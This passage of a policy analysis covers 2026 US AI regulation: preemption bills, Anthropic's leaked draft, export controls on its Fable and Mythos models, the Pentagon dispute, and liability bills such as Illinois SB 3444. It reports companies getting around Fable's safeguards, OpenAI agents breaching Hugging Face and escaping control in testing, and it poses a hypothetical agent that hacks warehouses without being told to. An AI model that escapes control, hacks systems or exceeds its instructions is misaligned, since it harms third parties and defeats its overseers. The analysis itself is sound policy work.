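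US senators were negotiating legislation under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test their models, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. They were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court, and an override of state laws on some of the same risks. Government testing would probably have made this a strict substitute for the state laws, but its strength depended on details the senators had not agreed on, including what would count as "reasonable".

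Leaders of several large AI companies were calling for slower development. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described growing warnings from the industry and little urgency in Washington. President Trump said existing powers were enough, which suggested he might not sign a new law.

On September 16 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups asked for mandatory standards written by the government, independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. They opposed giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

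The talks had stalled by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Anthropic chose the terms, so the bill is the most detailed record of what a frontier developer wanted from Congress. Anthropic's allies expected a strong bill because the company had funded the campaign for AI safety rules.

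Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require independent evaluators to assess developers' models and practices. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could accept payment from the developers they assessed, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The thresholds match California's, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

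Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) complained that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim's other main complaint was that blocking a dangerous model would be much harder, because Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge, who would not defer to its view or the evaluators'.

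If an evaluator concluded that a released model could help someone start an epidemic, both bills would give the evaluator three days to alert the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could then suspend the model immediately, and any dispute would come afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available while officials prepared a case and a judge considered it. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

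The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are under existing law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks an injunction, and this clause could block a judge in a case like that from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe.

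Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, publicly answered the critics in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced and disputed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He added that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any safety bill that didn't limit state or federal regulation, so on his account a law needed preemption to pass. He defended a court's role as a guard against abuse, comparing it to urgent action on workplace safety or chemicals, and said that the draft left state liability law and export controls unchanged.

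Mowshowitz found the comparison with workplace safety unpersuasive because a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. He noted that judges in workplace cases can issue a temporary order before the company is notified. He thought the government should be able to stop a model before arguing its case, especially if its main source of information was an evaluator chosen by the developer.

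Anthropic's defenders have a few good points. Like the law in Illinois, the strictest state, the draft did not license auditors, and no frontier statute lets officials block a model before release. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic also had particular reason to distrust executive power after the June export-control order against its models. But the FRONTIER Act already had safeguards against arbitrary orders, including time limits and a hearing at which the government must justify itself, and Anthropic could have asked for stronger versions of those.

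Commerce's lack of power to update the rules is harder to defend. It could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer do so instead. Only another act of Congress could tighten the rules, even though Anthropic expects AI to advance very quickly. If the federal rule started out as strict as the states' rules and then stayed fixed, it would come to exempt developers from any stricter rules that states later tried to adopt.

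The draft combines two kinds of request on the scale. The evaluations and security rules would burden a class that includes Anthropic. The override and the court procedure would relieve the whole frontier industry, though Anthropic's experience in June may explain why it wanted the court procedure so much.

The proposals differ most in what they would require of developers in return for overriding state laws.

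| Proposal | State laws overridden | Federal duties in return | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI | None | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits | Courts, if a developer breaks the rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The same duties, plus continuous assessment of the richest developers | Commerce Secretary, with later review |
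| Senate draft, September 2026 | Some laws on model risks | Duty of care and government testing | The government, with court review |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, plus state orders to suspend models | Evaluation by self-certified firms, security rules | A federal court, if Commerce asks |

No single explanation fits all the developers. Google and Meta supported a moratorium with no federal duties, which fits the view that they sought relief from regulation. OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 is ambiguous because one of its two routes imposed real duties. Anthropic opposed the moratorium and supported state laws that imposed duties on it, so relief can't have been its only aim. But its own bill offered less than the FRONTIER Act and would have stopped states from doing more, which suggests that it highly valued protection from stricter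 rules or expected Congress to pass nothing stronger.

### After the leak

Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite its preemption clause, which Cimino called "not precise enough". He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. Anthropic's allies in the safety movement had turned against its draft, so the change fits the forecast that what developers ask for depends on the opposition they face.

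In December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. The bill is therefore weaker evidence of what he personally wanted, but it is still good evidence of what his company told Congress it could accept, because the company's lobbyists presented it.

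Congress has not passed any of these bills. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks in October. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Until then the state laws remain in force, and a developer that wants them overridden will probably have to accept stronger federal duties than those in Anthropic's draft.

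## Decisions that agencies make for one company

When the White House invited proposals in 2025, no frontier developer publicly asked for relief for itself alone. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each negotiating with federal officials over who could use a particular model and when. Decisions like these belong at the first step of the scale. In making them, an official may suspend a rule for one company or impose a restriction that its rivals don't face.

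### Sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes are the most orderly form of one-company relief because a statute sets who may apply and what they must do in return. Utah opened one of the first for AI under a 2024 law. A company that wants to test an AI product must explain to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy why the likely benefit to consumers outweighs the risk, and show that it can pay for the test and monitor it. The office then negotiates an agreement that limits the test, for example to a certain number of users, and lists the rules the office will relax. The company might get lower fines, or time to fix a problem before the state penalizes it. Every rule that the agreement doesn't list still applies.

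Utah's best-known participants are startups. ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers, got the first agreement. Doctronic got permission for its software to renew about 190 common prescriptions, provided that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Frontier developers need such waivers less because Utah mostly relaxes rules about professions such as medicine, which affect the company that offers the finished service before the company that supplies the underlying model. A developer can still gain indirectly if a startup pays to use its model.

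Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025.

| | Utah's program | Cruz's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Companies testing an AI product in Utah | Companies developing or using AI products |
| Which rules | State rules listed in the agreement | Federal regulations listed in the application |
| Who decides | The AI policy office, with the agency concerned | The agency that enforces the rule, with an appeal to the White House science office |
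| How long | 12 months, plus one extension of up to 12 | Two years, renewable up to ten in total |
| Main terms | Limits on the test, monitoring and reports to the state | A plan to reduce risks, and disclosure of harm; customers can still sue |

Under Cruz's bill, an agency that failed to answer in time would lose its chance to object. If the agency refused a company's request, the company could appeal to an office whose director the president appoints, which would leave more room for political influence than Utah's program does. The tariff exclusions are a reason for concern, because donors to the president's party did better in the exclusion process that had less oversight.

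A waiver for one company can also lead to a broader change. Cruz's bill would have the White House office recommend to Congress each year which waived rules to amend or repeal for everyone. Something similar has happened in Utah. The state's office studied mental health chatbots while ElizaChat was in the program, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law for all such chatbots.

Cruz's bill would give frontier developers little relief from safety rules for now, because it covers only federal rules and the safety statutes that bind these developers are state laws. If Congress let the Commerce Department write safety rules and didn't exclude them from the sandbox, a developer could ask to have them suspended for a single model.

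### The executive order of June 2026

Frontier developers have mostly dealt with agencies over restrictions instead. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on early government access to powerful models. It directs the National Security Agency to decide, through classified tests of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they help officials select those partners. A separate clause bars reading this part of the order as authorizing mandatory licensing.

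Industry leaders had already weakened the order. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and Trump was due to sign a version in May. The White House canceled the ceremony hours before it began, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. Some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The callers sought relief for a class of developers, and because they did so by phone, no lobbying report would show what they asked for. After Trump signed the order, Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also praised it.

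### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality.

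Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it needs a license for a certain kind of export, effective immediately. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, described this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Export rules cover the release of controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. But someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence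 users from countries such as Russia and China, but its letter covered all foreigners. The department could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions. Rozenshtein offered another argument, that answers useful for building cyberweapons might themselves be controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the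 method exposed only minor flaws. In its tests, eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

If Anthropic was right, the government was punishing one company for something its rivals' models could also do. Rozenshtein noted that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. If Sacks was right, Anthropic had already turned down a request, which would explain why it got an order. Officials published too little evidence to show which account was right.

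A startup, Legion Legaltech, sued over the letter on June 23, while Anthropic negotiated. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

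Anthropic had good reason to negotiate even if the letter was unlawful. A court could have taken months to rule, and Anthropic lost customers each week it was offline. Officials with a weak legal case can still get their way when a company needs an answer quickly.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called it the first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told staff that this was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, The Information reported.

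Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the go-ahead, and OpenAI set the public launch for July 9. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." Lutnick, however, used the word "approve" for what his department had done with Fable a week earlier.

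### Licensing in practice

In October Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called these arrangements a "de facto" licensing system, an argument he had already made in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that officials were setting the standards for new models, choosing who got early access and deciding when the public could have them. No single step amounted to licensing, but in his view the export controls on Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's cooperation was hardly voluntary.

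By contrast, the order itself creates no license, and Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one without authority from Congress. That is right, but developers had seen Commerce restrict Fable under export law, so they had reason to comply with requests that had no legal force.

For a developer, the arrangement is in some ways worse than licensing. An ordinary licensing agency publishes its criteria, so an applicant knows what to do and can appeal if officials ignore those criteria. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. More than two months later, the public still did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the treatment of Fable "arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

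Pressure from officials did lead to some safety work. Anthropic built a better filter, and government researchers tested, or planned to test, the safeguards on both companies' models. But these gains depend on which model happens to worry officials, who may not press another developer whose model has the same weakness.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger the department's systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified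 work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

According to Anthropic's (2026) appeal brief, Hegseth relied on two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on March 26. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Anthropic therefore lost Pentagon contracts and that defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic could still sell Claude elsewhere, and the contractors could still use it in other work, MeriTalk reported.

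The courts stayed divided. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models could endanger military users.

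On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

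The Pentagon has a fair point that a military customer need not accept a supplier's terms, but it could have bought from someone else. The designation also restricted what other companies could use in their work for the department. Anthropic had sought contract terms only for itself, but because of the dispute it lost business with customers who had no part in the negotiation.

### Whether discretion makes general rules attractive

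Developers might want rules that officials must apply equally, because a government that can favor a company can also punish it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fixed rule would cost a developer $100m a year, while case-by-case decisions would cost it $40m when officials like it and $400m when they don't. Its expected cost under case-by-case decisions is $40m plus $360m times the chance that officials dislike it, so it should prefer the fixed rule if that chance is above one in six.

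A developer with friends in office may put the chance at 5 percent, which makes its expected cost $58m. But if the chance rises to 50 percent under the next president, the expected cost becomes $220m, and the average over two terms of equal length is $139m. The developer should then prefer the fixed rule, even though discretion costs it less today. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

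Well-connected companies may still expect to benefit from agencies' discretion. They might doubt that a disfavored company would lose so much, or think they can win over the next president. Size also helps, since OpenAI could send experts to Washington for the length of a government test, while a small developer might not be able to spare them. If such tests become routine, they could hold back newcomers, which Stigler would have expected established companies to welcome.

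Connections had limits in 2026, however. Altman met Trump at a gathering of world leaders on June 17, but nine days later OpenAI had to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. The technology industry had counted heavily on Trump's light approach to AI, but by the end of June his plans for vetting models had some in the industry wishing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

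The developers' own statements also favor general rules. On the day of the export-control letter, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it called for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", and that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for releases. Anthropic had an obvious motive, since it had just lost its newest models for 19 days. OpenAI's statement is better evidence, because the company had received gentler treatment and won the Pentagon's business.

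When they needed a decision, however, both companies dealt with officials separately, each over its own model. Anthropic offered computing power and staff that another developer might not be able to match. This fits the forecast that companies will make individual requests when agencies rule on one company at a time.

The rules they asked for also cover only their own industry. A release process for frontier models belongs at the class step, even if officials apply it equally. Arbitrary treatment therefore seems to push developers from the first step of the scale to the second, but these disputes gave them no reason to seek changes for companies outside AI.

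## What AI developers sought in liability legislation

Negligence and product liability law apply to every industry, so a developer that wants protection from lawsuits can seek either an exemption or a change to the general rules. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI backed an exemption in Illinois's SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over the worst disasters their models might cause. Anthropic publicly opposed the bill.

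### What a victim has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that courts treat breaking a safety law or ignoring the industry's usual precautions as strong evidence of carelessness, but that a developer can still lose even if it obeyed every regulation.

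Proving a case against an AI developer is often hard. A woman whose bank password was stolen using an AI model may never learn that AI was involved. Ramakrishnan expects victims of glaring failures, such as a chatbot that urges a child toward suicide, to find enough evidence eventually. But the expense of gathering it lowers their settlements and may stop some from suing. Negligence law also rarely compensates people for lost money or distress alone. And if a criminal misuses a model, courts may disagree about whether its developer is responsible, as they have about gun makers.

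Product liability claims can be easier for victims to win because some of the rules don't require proof of carelessness. But no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling. Even if other courts follow *Garcia*, product liability probably won't cover models that a company uses only internally, since it doesn't sell them.

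The frontier safety laws don't fill these gaps. Only the state attorney general can enforce them in California, New York and Illinois, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An injured person seeking compensation therefore has to rely on older law, and might get nothing if developers were shielded from it.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Many of the suits against OpenAI concern what ChatGPT told users. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal nonprofit, filed three in San Francisco on October 16, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another plaintiff alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable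 For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general sued the company and Sam Altman personally on June 1. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The July attack on Hugging Face led to a different kind of suit. On September 29 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. It might have argued that its agents did the hacking on their own, but a California law in force since January bars that defense (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). That law covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it applies to banks and hospitals as much as to developers. It is a burden at the fourth step of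 the targeting scale.

California's suit followed in November. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

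Attorney General Rob Bonta also wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*. That is close to an accusation of recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known and serious risk, whereas a careless company may never have noticed the risk. SB 3444 would have made this distinction decisive in suits over the largest disasters.

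### SB 3444, clause by clause

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on February 4, 2026. It covers a class of developers, those that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing power. There is no revenue threshold, so a startup with one such model would qualify, as would Google.

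The protection applies only to "critical harms", in which at least 100 people die or are seriously injured, or property damage reaches $1 billion. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If a hacker directed a model to destroy $2 billion of equipment, neither condition would be met, and the developer would get no protection.

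A developer would be protected from liability for a critical harm only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published and followed a safety protocol before release, and published a report summarizing its test results at release.

These conditions are easy to meet because developers write the protocols themselves. A protocol must give a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them and contains no penalties. A developer could apparently satisfy the clause on outside assessors by saying it would use none. It could also redact trade secrets, and it could skip both documents for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

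A developer that had produced a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's code of practice, or by letting a federal agency test its models and publish findings about released ones. Six months earlier, OpenAI had proposed nearly the same routes to Governor Newsom for SB 53. Compliance with another state's similar law would count too, so a developer already following SB 53 might have won protection in Illinois without doing anything new.

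All of SB 3444 would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. OpenAI wanted both SB 3444 and a federal law, but a federal safety law without a liability shield could have ended the Illinois shield.

The bill also doesn't seem to account for models still being tested. Its conditions refer to what a developer published before or at a model's release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. If such a model caused a critical harm, a court would have to decide whether the developer had failed the conditions or the conditions didn't apply.

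### One disaster under two laws

Suppose a user tells a newly released AI agent to make money trading food. Without the user's knowledge, the agent hacks into cold-storage warehouses to create a shortage, ruining $1.2 billion worth of food and equipment. A grocer loses $3 million of stock. The developer had skipped a test for this kind of behavior that its rivals routinely run, but nobody at the company had seen any sign of danger.

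The grocer has a good case under existing negligence law, because the rivals' practice is strong evidence that the developer was careless. If he can also show that the test would probably have caught the problem, he should recover his $3 million.

Under SB 3444, the grocer would probably get nothing. The damage exceeds $1 billion, and the hacking would be a crime if a person did it. A court might find that the user's instruction was meaningful human intervention, but the user hadn't asked for any hacking. The developer was careless but not reckless, and it followed its published protocol, which didn't mention the missing test. The grocer could sue the user, but the user probably wasn't at fault and probably couldn't pay.

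Small changes to the facts alter the result under the bill.

| Change to the facts | Grocer's award under existing law | Under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3m | Nothing |
| Total damage is $900m | $3m | $3m |
| The user ordered the hacking | $3m, if the court finds the misuse foreseeable | The same |
| A manager knew of the danger and released the agent anyway | $3m, perhaps plus punitive damages | The same |
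| The published protocol had promised the test | $3m | $3m |

Under the threshold in the second row, a careless developer could owe victims $900 million for a $900 million disaster and nothing for a larger one. The last row is probably worse for safety, because a developer that promised more tests in its protocol would have more ways to lose its protection.

### The fight over the bill

OpenAI said it supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* calls this a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

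*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Anthropic came out against the bill in April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates its scope, since it covered only critical harms and left reckless developers liable, but the law professors Munis interviewed also criticized the bill. Anat Lior said the law typically holds companies liable for highly dangerous activities regardless of their state of mind. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

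The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. An opponent of the bill commissioned the poll, and the question apparently left out the bill's conditions. Fewer people might have objected if they had known that reckless developers would still be liable, but that seems very unlikely to have reversed such a large majority.

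The bill never reached a committee vote. After several deadline extensions, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the safety law Illinois passed instead, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). SB 315 contains no such shield.

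### Other routes to a shield

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have had a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. The policy writer Dean Ball argued for a similar system that year. In his version, developers that chose to follow a private governing body's rules would be protected from suits over what their customers did with the models.

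Certification addresses the main complaint about SB 3444, since someone other than the developer decides whether the developer's precautions are good enough. But the certifiers would depend on developers for business, so they might compete to be lenient. Critics had the same fear about the evaluators in Anthropic's draft federal bill.

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from suits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals use. Developers would have to publish documents describing what a model can do and how it is meant to behave, and would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis could still sue the doctor, who usually has malpractice insurance, whereas a victim of the disasters that SB 3444 covered might have only a terrorist or an AI agent to blame.

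All three proposals belong at the class step. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 fits the prediction from Wilson's scheme that developers would seek narrower relief in liability law than in copyright. OpenAI could have asked Illinois to limit damages in every negligence case, which would have gained it manufacturers and doctors as allies but provoked opposition from trial lawyers. Illinois courts had already struck down a general limit of that kind, so the narrower request may have looked safer legally as well as politically.

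### Proposals to widen liability

The day after Cunningham filed SB 3444, Illinois Senator Rachel Ventura introduced a bill with the opposite aim, covering product liability suits against AI developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) would also treat a company that substantially alters someone else's AI system as a developer.

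The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people harmed by them sue in federal court, according to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*. This classification would settle the question that *Garcia* left open. The act would also let states pass stronger protections, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, whereas most of the federal safety bills would not. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act of March 2026 combines similar product claims with a duty of care for developers.

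The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, went further with a model bill that imposes strict liability, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. In October 2026, House Democrats followed with a draft to widen liability. Both proposals apply specifically to AI, so neither belongs above the industry step.

| Proposal | What it would do | Step and type |
|---|---|---|
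| Illinois SB 3444 | Bar suits over critical harms unless the developer was reckless or worse | Class, relief |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Give developers of certified models a defense | Class, relief |
| RISE Act | Bar suits against developers over professionals' use of AI | Class, relief |
| Illinois SB 3502 (Ventura) | Set terms for product liability suits against developers | Industry, burden |
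| AI LEAD Act | Treat AI systems as products nationwide | Industry, burden |
| Trump America AI Act draft | Add a duty of care and product claims | Industry, burden |

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic split

Money alone doesn't easily explain Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444. The company already published a safety plan and test results, so the bill would have protected it about as much as it protected OpenAI. If Anthropic wanted the protection without the bad publicity, it could have kept quiet and let OpenAI do the lobbying. Olson's theory predicts this kind of free riding, but Anthropic publicly opposed the bill.

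Anthropic may also have had a subtler commercial motive. If it believes that it is more careful than its rivals, it should expect negligence suits to cost them more than they cost Anthropic. The bill it preferred, SB 3261, would also have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That bill would have cost OpenAI more than Anthropic, because OpenAI was already facing suits over teenagers, while Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults.

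The shield in SB 3444 would probably not have applied to the suits OpenAI faced, since none of them seems to concern a single disaster with 100 victims or $1 billion of damage. So OpenAI wasn't simply trying to escape those suits. It may have cared more about uniform rules, since the bill accepted the European and federal commitments OpenAI had already made. But uniformity didn't require a shield, and SB 3444 contained almost nothing else. OpenAI's later endorsement of SB 315 suggests that it could accept a bill without one, though by then the Illinois legislature was unlikely to offer any such protection.

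Reputation probably mattered too. Anthropic was already funding the campaign for AI safety rules, and supporting a liability shield for mass-casualty disasters would have embarrassed it. Concern for its reputation didn't deter OpenAI in April, but that was before the Hugging Face attack and before OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53.

The best evidence for a principled motive is that Anthropic held a similar position in private. Anthropic says the federal bill it circulated confidentially left state liability law unchanged, although the company could have asked for protection from liability. The same draft would have stopped state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. In 2024, the company had also asked California not to sue developers over their safety practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic has fairly consistently accepted that developers should pay for the harm they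 cause, while resisting early intervention by states. It could hold this position on principle, or because it is confident that it won't cause a disaster.

Besides disagreeing on liability, the two companies have split over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

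### The case for a conditional shield

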